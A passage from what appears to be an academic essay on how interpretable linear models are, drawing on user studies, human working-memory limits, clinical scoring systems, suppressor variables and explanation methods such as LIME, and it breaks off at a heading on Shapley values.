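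The researchers also tested whether people would notice when the model was badly wrong. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so their prediction for an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and only 726 square feet was $1.5 million. Anyone who saw the weights could work out that the two extra bathrooms accounted for $700,000 of that prediction. Yet people who saw the weights corrected it less than people who did not. With two features, the average estimate was $1.48 million among people who saw the weights and $1.36 million among those who did not. With eight features, the averages were $1.38 million and $1.25 million. The second experiment produced the same pattern.

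The harm disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants estimated the price of every apartment before they saw any model. Those who then saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes as well as the others did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons why the first two experiments had gone differently. Seeing the weights may have distracted people from the strange combination of rooms. And people who had accurately guessed the model's inflated price may have stuck close to that guess in their own estimates.

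In the fourth experiment, the researchers removed the guessing step and warned half the participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights valued the apartment at $1.43 million on average, and people with the black box valued it at $1.32 million. With the warning, both groups averaged $1.27 million.

This experiment used only the two-feature model, so a large number of inputs cannot explain why people overlooked the mistake. Showing them two weights was enough to produce the effect. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute it to too much information on the screen, which they distinguish from an overloaded working memory. The result is a problem for anyone who hopes a decomposable model will be easy to check, because participants could read the weight responsible for the error and still did not act on it.

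### Calculating with a worksheet

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,000 participants online and asked each to work through every step of a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear model) and a small neural network by hand. The models had two, three or five inputs, and the network had three rectified linear units per layer. For the logistic regression and the network, participants filled in a worksheet with a blank for every product and every total.

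Participants first worked out whether the model's output was yes or no for a given case. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new output. For this "what if" question, participants could see their earlier calculation but had no blanks to fill in for a new one. Guessing would give the right answer half the time on each question. The researchers analysed the answers of the 930 people who passed a simple addition test and said they had really tried.

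| Model | Ran the model correctly | Answered "what if" correctly | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

More than a third of the participants got the wrong answer when they simulated a logistic regression with at most five inputs, although the worksheet set out every step. Slack and colleagues suspect that some people did not understand the task. Even so, the result suggests that a large share of people can fail to simulate a model that is simulatable by any reasonable definition.

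This experiment is one of the few that add layers while keeping the inputs the same, since all three kinds of model used the same data. People ran the networks almost as accurately as the logistic regressions, and the small difference could be due to chance. On the "what if" question, they did clearly worse with the networks, where their answers were no better than guessing. In a logistic regression, one can multiply the change in the input by its weight and add the result to the old total, but in a network the same change passes through every hidden unit in the first layer, may switch some of them on or off, and affects everything that follows. The "what if" result is evidence that layers make a model harder to follow even when the number of inputs stays the same, which Levin's broad claim does not allow for.

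However, the networks also required much longer calculations. One worksheet for a two-input network contained 18 multiplications, while a logistic regression with the same inputs needs two. Every logistic regression in the experiment took fewer steps than every network, so the harm may have come from the number of steps rather than the layers themselves. Slack and colleagues concluded that people seem to struggle with models that take more than 100 operations, but only networks took that many.

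The experiment provides less evidence about the effect of the number of inputs. People took longer as the number of operations rose, but their accuracy fell clearly only for decision trees. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports this drop in accuracy for models in general. The number of operations in a logistic regression depends only on the number of inputs, so the results imply that going from two inputs to five had no clear effect on people's accuracy with the linear model, at least when they had a worksheet. The researchers had planned to include models with ten inputs, but dropped them because people took so long in a pilot study. Some participants spent more than half an hour on a network with at most five inputs.

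People can make mistakes in a long sum even if every step is easy, and Slack and colleagues expected that everyone would eventually make one in a very large model. If a person gets 99 per cent of steps right, the chance of finishing n steps without a mistake is 0.99ⁿ, which is 95 per cent for five steps, 37 per cent for 100 and about one in 80 billion for 2,500. A mistake in a linear unit may still leave the answer unchanged, because one wrong product shifts the total by a limited amount. In a deep network, later layers can magnify an early mistake.

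### Rules to skip and concepts to learn

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied which ways of making an explanation larger slow people down. The explanations were decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules, for recommending meals and medicines to aliens, a setting in which no one could have prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to choose a recommendation, to check one, or to decide whether a recommendation would still be right if one fact about the alien changed. The researchers recruited 900 people but analysed fewer than 400, mainly because the rest failed the practice questions.

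Each additional rule added about one second to the average response time, and each newly defined concept, such as a name for a recurring combination of conditions, added about six. This is probably because people could scan the rules and skip those that did not apply, whereas the researchers had designed the questions so that every concept mattered. The non-zero inputs of a linear threshold unit are more like concepts than rules in this respect, because a person cannot skip any of the inputs.

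The result for concepts also bears on hidden units. Søgaard compared hidden units to harmless shorthand such as the concept of mass. But physicists have used that concept for years, while a person who inspects a trained network meets all its hidden units for the first time. Lage and colleagues found that new shorthand slowed people down. People answered between 8 and 13 seconds faster when the rules repeated a combination of conditions in full than when a separate line gave it a name.

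None of these variations had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. This doesn't show that people can handle rule sets of any length, since the longest had ten rules. The researchers had also told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder rule sets were likely to slow people down rather than cause more errors, and they had excluded the people most likely to make mistakes. Overall, participants answered questions about a changed fact less accurately than they chose recommendations.

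### Variables that people must consider together

Graeme Halford, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, looked for a limit on human reasoning that does not depend on a task's length. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), he and three colleagues tested how well people understand interactions between variables. Participants had to complete a written description of an interaction shown in bar graphs.

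To illustrate the task, suppose a new lender's scores, unlike those of the lender in earlier sections, contain interactions. A pair of bars shows how much savings raise an applicant's score. In a two-way interaction, savings might raise it more for people who have just started a job than for people who have held one for years, so the reader has to compare two differences. In a three-way interaction, the gap between those differences depends on something else, such as whether the applicant owns a home. Each further yes-or-no variable doubles the number of bars and adds another layer of comparison, so a four-way interaction has 16 bars and a five-way interaction has 32.

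The participants were 30 academics, according to *How much information is too much information?* (2005), a University of Queensland press release about the experiment. They were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and some said that "everything fell apart" at that point. With five-way interactions they did no better than chance. Halford and his colleagues concluded that a structure of four variables is at the limit of what people can process.

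The participants could not describe how the variables worked together, even though they had the complete data in front of them and could have looked up the height of any bar. Halford's result suggests that plotting a network's behaviour stops being enough to understand it after only a few inputs. With five yes-or-no inputs, a computer can display the network's output for every case in 32 bars, but a person may be unable to say what pattern they form. The experiment was small and used only one kind of task, so the exact position of the limit is less certain than its existence.

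### Why a plain sum escapes this limit

The limit of four applies to variables that a person must consider at the same time, so it does not rule out understanding a linear unit with five inputs. In *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips measure a task's difficulty by the number of interacting variables in its hardest step. Counting the peas in a box takes many steps, but none of them is demanding. "The boy the girl the man saw met slept" has only nine words, but most readers struggle with it because they have to work out who saw, who met and who slept all at once.

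A person can compute a weighted sum one small step at a time, as in counting peas. Each multiplication involves a weight, an input and their product, and each addition involves the old total, the product and the new total. Because the inputs do not interact, no step involves more than three numbers, whether the unit has two inputs or ten thousand.

Halford, Wilson and Phillips illustrate the contrast with the choice of a restaurant. How much you spend may depend on how much money you have. The importance of the occasion may matter more when you have plenty of money, and hunger may make you extravagant, but only if you are not really poor. Someone predicting your choice has to relate money, importance, hunger and restaurant at once. If each factor added a fixed amount to the bill, they could deal with the factors one at a time and remember only the running total.

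This counts against Levin's broad claim. People can easily add up five separate contributions, but they can't grasp five interacting inputs together. The limit Halford measured therefore depends on interactions, and the number of inputs matters only because it determines how many can interact.

People get around the limit in two ways, which Halford and colleagues call segmentation and conceptual chunking. Segmentation means breaking a task into steps and doing them in order, as in a sum. In conceptual chunking, people combine several variables into one and stop thinking about the parts. Speed, for instance, is a single quantity that represents a relation between distance and time. When people chunk variables, they lose access to the relations inside the chunk.

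Both methods help a person calculate a linear unit's answer, but neither gives a short reason for it. To judge whether savings decided a loan application, someone could add the other 9,999 contributions into one subtotal and check whether savings raised it above the threshold. That comparison is easy because it involves only a few numbers. But the subtotal doesn't show what each of the other inputs contributed, so if the applicant asks why it was so low, the person has to go back through all 9,999 numbers.

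### How much people can hold in mind

Storing information is a separate problem from relating it. Someone who adds 79 and 86 in their head relates the digits by adding them, and stores the 5 from the units column while working on the tens. The estimate of about seven items that George Miller made famous in 1956 concerns storage. Later work, associated especially with the psychologist Nelson Cowan, puts the figure at three to five when people cannot rehearse or group the items. By that estimate, most people could keep in mind the four reasons a US lender may give for a refusal, but not the ten words that contributed most to a spam verdict.

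An item in memory can be a chunk of any size. Lage and colleagues give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are much easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. Whether a long list of inputs overloads memory therefore depends on whether a person can group them. Someone reading the weights of Burrell's spam filter might group "click", "guarante" and "visit" as advertising words and treat them as one item. It would be much harder to group 784 pixel weights that follow no familiar pattern.

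Memory limits matter for understanding that requires keeping a reason in mind and using it, for example to predict what would happen in a similar case. They do not make a model opaque on their own, since people can write things down. They may be why the clear eight-feature model did so badly in the apartment experiments, although the researchers did not measure memory load.

### Practising in four dimensions

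Halford said in the press release that people can conceive of at most four dimensions. However, the dimensions in the bar-graph task were variables in a relation, not directions in space. Levin's example concerns spatial intuition, and other researchers have tested whether practice can extend that intuition beyond three dimensions.

*Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans* (Aflalo and Graziano, 2008) reported that people could learn to navigate a computer-generated maze with four spatial dimensions. Participants followed a winding corridor to its end and then pointed back towards the start, which they could no longer see. The screen showed a flat projection of the maze, with colours from red to blue marking positions along the fourth dimension. According to *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces* (Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh, 2020), a review of such experiments, only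 five adults took part, and they practised at home for up to an hour a day over several weeks. By the end, participants pointed more accurately than two simulated navigators that used only three-dimensional reasoning.

In *Human four-dimensional spatial intuition in virtual reality*, Brinkmann, Wang and colleagues (2009) asked four adults to judge lengths and angles in four-dimensional shapes, shown one three-dimensional slice at a time. The answers were related to the true values, which accounted for between 29 and 81 per cent of the variation in the answers, depending on the person and the task.

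Good performance does not prove that people picture four dimensions. Wang later objected that people could find their way back in the maze without doing so, and that a length has only one dimension and an angle two, even in a four-dimensional shape. A person can solve the maze by keeping a running total of the steps taken along each axis. If someone moves 3 steps along the first axis, 2 along the fourth, and then 1 back along the first, the totals for the four axes are 2, 0, 0 and 2, so the way home is −2, 0, 0 and −2. This method would work just as well in a maze with ten thousand dimensions, given enough paper to record the totals, and like a weighted sum it requires no picture.

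To rule out such shortcuts, Wang asked three adults to judge hypervolume, the four-dimensional counterpart of volume. Their estimates rose with the true values, but other researchers disputed whether even this task requires a four-dimensional representation. Ogmen and colleagues describe another experiment, in which 12 people explored a four-dimensional cube for up to three hours and then navigated between points around it. Eight reached at least 70 per cent of the points, three did poorly and one dropped out.

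He, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces*, used a task that relies more on seeing than on calculating. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and watched two moving wireframe shapes. Both turned, but one also changed shape, and participants had three seconds to say which. When they could move their heads, five participants were right about 97 per cent of the time with ordinary cubes and about 90 per cent with projections of four-dimensional ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but five people are too few to establish that the two tasks are equally easy, especially as the experimenters had excluded a sixth for doing little better than chance in an earlier session. He and colleagues call the result "3 1/2 D perception" because participants used four-dimensional information, but there was no evidence that they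 experienced a four-dimensional object.

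## When many inputs are easy to read and two are misread

The number of inputs alone doesn't determine how readable a linear model is, since some with hundreds of inputs are easy to read and some with only two regularly mislead people. Levin's example, however, implies that a linear unit with enough inputs is opaque whatever its weights are. Räz (2024) comes close to agreeing in *ML interpretability*. He asks why linear models are considered interpretable at all, and concludes that models generally become less interpretable as they gain inputs.

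### Why linear models count as interpretable

Räz names four properties. The graph of a linear model is flat, and one can draw it for one or two inputs. Each weight has a plain meaning, because it is how strongly an input counts. The inputs do not interact, so the output is a sum of separate contributions. Finally, the same change in an input produces the same change in the output everywhere, so anyone who knows how the model behaves near one case knows how it behaves near all of them. (Räz discusses models with continuous outputs. In a linear threshold unit, the last property holds for the score but not for the answer.)

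Of the four properties, only the ability to draw the graph depends on the number of inputs. Räz thinks it implausible that a linear model becomes fully uninterpretable just because nobody can draw it. Following Lipton, he says interpretability declines with more inputs because the calculations get longer and people may lose their overall grasp of how the inputs affect the output, even if they understand how linear models work in general.

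For Räz, interpretability is a matter of degree and depends on four things: the number of inputs, the size of the model, how irregular the effect of a single input can be, and how many inputs interact and in how complicated a way. Deep networks do badly on all four, so on this account the number of inputs is one of several causes of their opacity. But Räz allows that a person may easily grasp a small decision tree with many inputs, because they can ignore every input the tree never uses, and the same is true of a sparse linear model.

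### Equal weights

Like sparse models, models whose weights follow a regular pattern can be exceptions. One sentence can describe a majority vote of any size because all its weights are equal. Other regular patterns are also easy to describe. Suppose a unit for black-and-white pictures gives the 392 pixels in the left half a weight of 1 and the 392 in the right half a weight of −1, with white coded as 1, black as 0 and a threshold of 1. It outputs 1 if the left half has more white pixels than the right. A sufficient reason for its answer may be hundreds of pixels long, but anyone who knows the rule would understand the answer.

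Such a sentence helps only if the reader knows what the inputs are and how the modeller coded them. Dun & Bradstreet's phrase "equal weighting" described the weights, but the customer still did not know what value she was given for each factor.

### Scoring systems

Doctors have long used sums with few inputs and nearly equal weights. The CHADS₂ score estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. According to *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (2015), the score's inventors gave 1 point each for recent heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and 2 points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. The name lists the items, so a doctor who remembers it can recall the model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) counts scoring systems among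 the easiest models to understand and notes that they are deliberately built without interactions. Unequal points and wider ranges of scores can still demand more mental effort than a short checklist with one point per item, according to *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026).

Panels of doctors wrote many of these scores by hand or by rounding the weights of an ordinary statistical model. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that learns them from data within minutes. The program looks for a model that predicts well with a limited number of non-zero weights, all whole numbers from −5 to 5. Trying every possibility is rarely practical, because choosing five inputs from 50 candidates and giving each a non-zero weight allows more than 200 billion combinations.

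Simple rounding works badly. In Liu and colleagues' example, a standard method that pushes weights towards zero gives 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. These round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the first input now counts no more than the third, and the fourth has disappeared. Their program instead takes three steps:

1. It adds inputs one at a time, keeping the ten best partial models at each stage. The weights must lie between −5 and 5 but need not be whole numbers yet.
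2. It searches for other selections of inputs that predict almost as well.
3. It multiplies the weights of each model by various factors before rounding them one after another, and keeps the factor that gives the best predictions. Doubling the weights in the example gives 2.9, 1.74, 1.66, 0.94, 0.46 and 0.30, which round to 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0 and keep the original proportions much better.

One of the resulting scores estimates the risk that a breast lesion is malignant, for patients who are having a biopsy:

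| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Oval shape | −2 |
| Irregular shape | 4 |
| Circumscribed (sharply defined) margin | −5 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | 2 |
| Age 60 or over | 3 |

A 65-year-old with an oval, sharply defined lesion scores −2 − 5 + 3 = −4, which a conversion table converts to a risk of 13.8 per cent. An irregular, spiky lesion in the same patient scores 9, and the risk is 71.4 per cent. On patients not used in training, the score had an AUC of 0.853, meaning that a randomly chosen malignant lesion scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one about 85 per cent of the time.

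The program also found a second score on the same data. It omits the oval shape, adds 1 point for an age of 45 or over, and has an AUC of 0.859. Liu and colleagues see this variety as an advantage, because doctors can choose the score that best fits their knowledge. But it also means that a reader who understands a score correctly could still be wrong about the disease. A reader of the first score might conclude that an oval shape is evidence against cancer, and a reader of the second that it makes no difference.

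A short score also depends on work that somebody does beforehand. The 2HELPS2B score predicts seizures from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. It has six items, one worth 2 points and the others worth 1. Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied it to recordings from a hospital in Taiwan in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*. The share of patients who had a seizure within 24 hours rose from 12 per cent at a score of 1 to 100 per cent at 4 or more, although only five recordings scored that high. Each recording took 250 readings a second from each of 21 electrodes, usually for at least 20 minutes, so most contained more than six million readings. The sum is easy to read because a neurologist had already done the hard part, recognising patterns in those readings and reducing them to five yes-or-no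 findings. The sixth item was whether the patient had a history of seizures.

### Weights as a picture

A unit for MNIST's handwritten digits has 784 weights. Few people would learn much from a list of them, but they are easier to read in a 28 by 28 grid, with light squares for positive weights and dark squares for negative ones. If the unit recognises zeros and its grid shows a light ring around a dark centre, a viewer sees at once that white pixels on the ring count towards a zero and white pixels in the middle count against it. In Halford's terms, the viewer has chunked hundreds of weights into two items. Brain researchers read weights in a similar way. *Decoding negative affect personality trait from patterns of brain activation* plots the weights of a model's voxels, the small cubes that make up a brain scan, as images of the brain so that readers can interpret them region by region.

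This works only if the inputs have meaningful positions and nearby weights are similar. If somebody shuffles the 784 pixels of every picture in the same way and shuffles the weights to match, every picture gets the same score as before, and the unit has the same number of inputs and the same weights. But the ring becomes a scatter of light and dark squares, and a viewer who does not know the shuffle learns almost nothing from it. Even when the pixels are in their correct positions, the image can be hard to interpret. Goodfellow and colleagues derived an image from the weights of a model for 3s and 7s, and people could not connect it with the difference between the two digits.

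### Drawing a case as a chain of segments

The computer scientist Boris Kovalerchuk has developed plots that show a linear model with many inputs in two dimensions, without the losses of a projection. *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates* (Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido, 2023) explains the method. The method divides every weight by the largest absolute weight, so that all the weights lie between −1 and 1. It then draws each input as a segment whose length is the input's value and whose angle to the horizontal has the scaled weight as its cosine, and joins the segments end to end. An input with the largest weight runs horizontally, one with a small weight runs almost vertically, and one with a negative weight leans backwards. Each segment moves the line sideways by its scaled weight times its input, so the horizontal position of the end point is the score divided by the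 largest absolute weight.

The lender approves a loan if 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ ≥ 30, where the inputs are years in the job, savings and income. Dividing by 3 gives weights of 0.67, 1 and 0.33, angles of about 48, 0 and 71 degrees, and a threshold of 10. For an applicant with three years in the job, £1,000 in savings and an income of £21,000, the segments move the line 2, 1 and 7 units to the right, so it just reaches the threshold. For an otherwise identical applicant who earns £20,000, the line stops at 9.67. These two applicants landed on the same spot when we dropped the income axis, but here their lines end in different places. The plot loses no information, because a reader can recover each input from its segment's length and its relative weight from the segment's angle.

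A plot can keep all the information and still be hard to read. Huber and colleagues' case studies use standard datasets with at most a few dozen inputs, but a plot for a 784-pixel picture could need hundreds of tiny segments. A computer could recover every pixel from it, but a person would see little more than the general shape of the line and where it ends. The plot is most useful when a few long, flat segments supply most of the score, but a short list of reasons would also work in that case.

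### Comparing weights

Huber and colleagues reject the view that linear models are always interpretable, and several of their objections apply even to models with very few inputs. They imagine a model that diagnoses cancer if 0.3 times a tumour's size in square millimetres, plus 0.4 times a measure of its shape, plus 0.5 times its percentage growth, exceeds 10. Growth appears to matter more than size because its weight is larger. But if we measure size in square centimetres, its weight becomes 30 and size appears to matter more, although no patient's diagnosis changes.

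They go further and argue that a sum of such different quantities has no medical meaning, which seems too strong. The lender's rule adds years to pounds, and "2 points for each year" is still clear. But their example shows that comparing the sizes of two weights makes sense only if the inputs share a scale. Pixels do, and so do the yes-or-no items of a scoring system.

Correlated inputs cause trouble even on a shared scale. *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* gives the standard formula for a linear model with two inputs, each rescaled to have the same spread. If r₁ and r₂ are the inputs' correlations with the outcome and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other, the first weight is

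(r₁ − r₁₂r₂) / (1 − r₁₂²),

and swapping r₁ and r₂ gives the second. Suppose r₁ = 0.60 and r₂ = 0.50. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the weights are also 0.60 and 0.50. If r₁₂ = 0.9, they become 0.79 and −0.21, so the second input now counts against an outcome that it tends to accompany. Now suppose that a new sample of people gives 0.55 for both r₁ and r₂. The weights become 0.29 and 0.29.

A change of only 0.05 in two correlations reversed the sign of one weight and cut the other by more than half. The predictions change much less. The weights add up to 0.58 in both samples, so anyone whose two inputs are equal gets the same score from either model. Most people's inputs are nearly equal because the correlation is 0.9. Modellers can stabilise the weights by penalising large ones, or make the model use only one of the two inputs. But Huber and colleagues warn that, without knowledge of causes,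 the model may drop the input that is the cause and keep the one that merely depends on it.

### An input that carries no information

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, constructed an even simpler case, in which a large weight belongs to an input that is unrelated to the outcome. Two sensors record a person's brain. Input 1 is the signal that researchers want plus noise, such as the heartbeat. Input 2 is the same noise alone. Let the signal be 1 in one experimental condition and −1 in the other:

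| Signal | Noise | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 1 − input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| −1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| −1 | −3 | −4 | −3 | −1 |

Input 1 alone is unreliable because it is higher in the second row than in the third, even though the signal is lower in the second. Input 2 alone is useless because it is the same in both conditions. But subtracting input 2 from input 1 recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. A reader who takes large weights as a sign of relevance will wrongly conclude that input 2 also picks up the signal. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who decides where to cut on this basis might remove the wrong tissue.

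Statisticians call an input like the second one a suppressor, because the model uses it to suppress noise in another input. In another example by Haufe and colleagues, the suppressor's weight is twice that of the informative input, although the suppressor's correlation with the condition is 0.04 and the informative input's is 0.83. The best combination of the two has a correlation of 0.92.

Part of that doubling again comes from scale, because the suppressor varies much less than the other input. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derived the best weights for a general version of the problem in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023). The suppressor's weight is −c·s₁/s₂ times the other weight, where c is the correlation between the noise in the two inputs, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of that noise. If we rescale the inputs so that s₁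 and s₂ are equal, the ratio is −c, so the suppressor's weight can't be larger in magnitude than the other. In Haufe and colleagues' example, rescaling reduces the suppressor's weight from twice the informative input's weight to about three-quarters of it, which is still large for an input with no information about the condition.

Haufe and colleagues correct this misreading by replacing each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's score, which measures how much the two vary together. They call the result an activation pattern. In the table, the score equals the signal, and input 1 rises and falls with it. Input 2 averages 0.5 whether the signal is 1 or −1, so its covariance with the score is zero. The pattern correctly shows that only the first sensor picks up the signal.

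### Is this opacity?

The reader of the two weights is right about how the model works, since the score does fall by 1 if input 2 rises by 1, but wrong about the brain. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) separates two meanings of "important" that people often confuse. An input can influence the model's decision, or it can be statistically related to what the model predicts. Suppressors are important only in the first sense. Räz similarly distinguishes understanding a model from using it to understand the world, and deals only with the former. By his standard, Haufe and colleagues' model is as interpretable as a model can be.

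Someone who knows only the weights still cannot tell why subtracting input 2 helps. With two inputs, the reason is easy to state, since the second sensor measures the noise in the first. In a unit with 10,000 inputs, any weight may partly reflect a signal and partly cancel noise in other inputs. Finding out requires the correlations among the inputs, almost 50 million of them, which are properties of the data and are not recorded in the model. Although a linear unit has no interactions between inputs, the reasons for its weights can involve every pair of them.

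The distinction matters to anyone checking a model for discrimination. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that a model may give weight to a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, only to remove that attribute's influence from other inputs. An auditor who had that weight removed could make the decisions less fair.

### Tests of explanation methods

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) tests Shapley values on an everyday example. Shapley values are one of the best-known methods for scoring how much each input contributed to a model's output. In the example, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to check for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise. A good model therefore subtracts the effect of breakfast. If the reading is 130 after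 100 units of carbohydrate, the model subtracts 40 for breakfast and gets 90, which suggests a healthy patient. If the reading is 130 after 20 units, it subtracts 8 and gets 122, which suggests diabetes.

An input's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction from adding that input to each possible set of the others. For this model, Shapley values link a large breakfast to a lower probability of diabetes, and a careless reader could conclude that carbohydrates protect against the disease. Martin and Haufe's modified version gives breakfast no importance, but it needs a diagram of what causes what, which the data alone are generally not enough to recover. Judging each input by itself would also give breakfast no importance, but Martin and Haufe point out that this approach misses inputs that matter only in combination, such as the two inputs of XOR.

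Wilming and colleagues worked out how a range of methods treat their two-input problem and found that most assign importance to the suppressor. Permutation importance, for example, shuffles an input's values among the cases and measures how much worse the predictions become. Shuffling the suppressor makes them worse because its values no longer match the noise. Explanations that describe the smallest change that would reverse a decision also involve the suppressor. A refused loan applicant could follow such advice and get the loan without becoming more likely to repay it. The methods that gave the suppressor no importance, including activation patterns, all use the correlations in the data as well as the model.

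Another possible remedy is to remove the correlations before training. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tested this by training a linear model and two kinds of neural network to tell T-shaped blocks from L-shaped ones in 64-pixel images. They then applied 16 explanation methods to the models. When neighbouring background pixels were correlated, the methods tended to pick out fewer of the shapes' pixels. Three of five techniques for removing the correlations brought the methods' average performance almost back to its level for uncorrelated backgrounds, but the benefit varied greatly between methods. In Wilming and colleagues' two-input problem, only one technique, which replaces each input with the part that the other inputs cannot predict, reduced the suppressor's weight to zero. Clark and colleagues note that this success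 does not extend to more inputs, and the same technique was among the least effective in the 64-pixel test.

Explanations can look convincing for reasons that have little to do with the model. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs. In one set of training pictures, a watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats. In another it appeared on half of each, and in a third it was absent. The first group of networks had learned to use the watermark, as shown by the drop in their accuracy when it no longer distinguished the animals. Yet five explanation methods highlighted it for all three groups, including the networks that had never seen one. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in how strongly the methods highlighted that area, while the kind of training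 explained at most 3 per cent. The explanations resembled the output of a simple edge-detecting filter. A picture of a linear unit's weights shows the actual weights, so it does not have this fault, but viewers may still prefer the shapes they already know.

### Two inputs that mean nothing

A model with only two inputs, no noise and no correlations can still be opaque if readers don't know what the inputs mean. Suppose a program compresses each 784-pixel picture into two numbers, p and q, each a different weighted sum of all the pixels, and a unit outputs 1 if 3p − 2q ≥ 5. A reader can plot this rule, calculate its output and find the smallest change that reverses an answer, but "p was high and q was low" explains nothing to someone who doesn't know what p and q measure. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* notes that even routine data preparation, such as rescaling, can change an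 input's meaning or units.

Multiplying out the two sums turns the rule into a linear threshold unit with 784 inputs, so compressing the inputs into two sums hides the high dimension without removing it. A neurologist who fills in a seizure score also reduces a huge number of readings to a few findings, but those findings have names and definitions that other doctors know.

### Which inputs burden a reader

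These cases suggest a narrower version of Levin's claim, that a linear model gets harder to read with each input whose weight fits no pattern the reader can use. A majority vote of any size has almost no such inputs, and the breast-lesion score has five, however many inputs the program considered. Shuffling the pixels of the unit that recognises zeros raises the number from almost none to almost all 784, although the unit has as many inputs as before.

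A short description of the weights is not always enough, because the reader also has to be able to use the pattern. Suppose a spam filter lists 10,000 words in alphabetical order, and their weights are the first 10,000 decimal digits of pi. One sentence describes the filter completely, so its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. But that sentence would not help anyone see why a particular email counted as spam, or predict the effect of changing a few words. A useful pattern has to connect the weights with something the reader already knows about the inputs, such as their position in a picture or their meaning. How hard the model is to understand therefore depends on the reader as well as the model. Someone who knew how the pixels had been shuffled could put them back and see the ring again.

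A model can be misread even when it has few weights. The suppressor, the correlated inputs and the compressed pictures each involve only two weights, but the reader lacks knowledge of the data or of what the inputs mean. More weights would make these problems worse, but removing weights does not solve them.

Levin's perceptron with ten thousand inputs illustrates opacity well if its weights are unrelated, but poorly if they are equal. Ordinary training selects weights for accuracy, without specially favouring patterns that people can use. So most trained perceptrons of that size would probably be hard to read, unless the modeller had required the weights to be few, equal or smooth.

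## Explaining a neural network by a linear approximation

Engineers often explain a neural network's answer by fitting a linear model to the network's behaviour and showing people the linear model's weights. Two of the best-known explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, work this way. The linear model is called a surrogate because people read it in place of the network. It has no layers or interactions, but it can have as many inputs as the network, and a short surrogate has to leave most of them out.

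### How LIME fits a surrogate

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one prediction at a time. Suppose a network rates a film review as positive. LIME then takes these steps:

1. It describes the review by its words, with a 1 for each word that is present. The network's own inputs may be much harder to read. For photographs, LIME uses patches of similar pixels instead of words.
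2. It makes thousands of altered copies of the review by deleting words at random.
3. It runs the network on each copy and records the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight that is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. It selects a fixed number of words, K, and fits a linear model to them by weighted least squares.

Take a review that consists of the words "not bad", and suppose the network gives these probabilities that it is positive:

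| Words kept | Probability |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "bad" | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.7 |

If all four versions count equally, the best linear fit adds 0.25 for "not" and subtracts 0.05 for "bad". It gives the full review 0.525, while the network gives it 0.7. If we almost ignore the version with neither word, because it is least like the original, the fit adds 0.6 for "not" and 0.3 for "bad", so "bad" now counts in the review's favour. The two words interact, so no linear model fits all four versions, and the explanation depends on which versions we care about. Zerilli mentions this choice of region as one of the main criticisms of LIME.

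The usual measure of a surrogate's faithfulness is R², the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. A surrogate that matches the network exactly has an R² of 1, and one that always gives the average output has an R² of 0. The fit that weights all four versions equally has an R² of 0.35.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on sparse linear models and decision trees, where they knew which inputs mattered. LIME found more than 90 per cent of those inputs. But these models used at most ten inputs for any one case, and the explanations could list ten, so the test does not cover cases where hundreds of inputs matter.

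### How Shapley values divide a prediction

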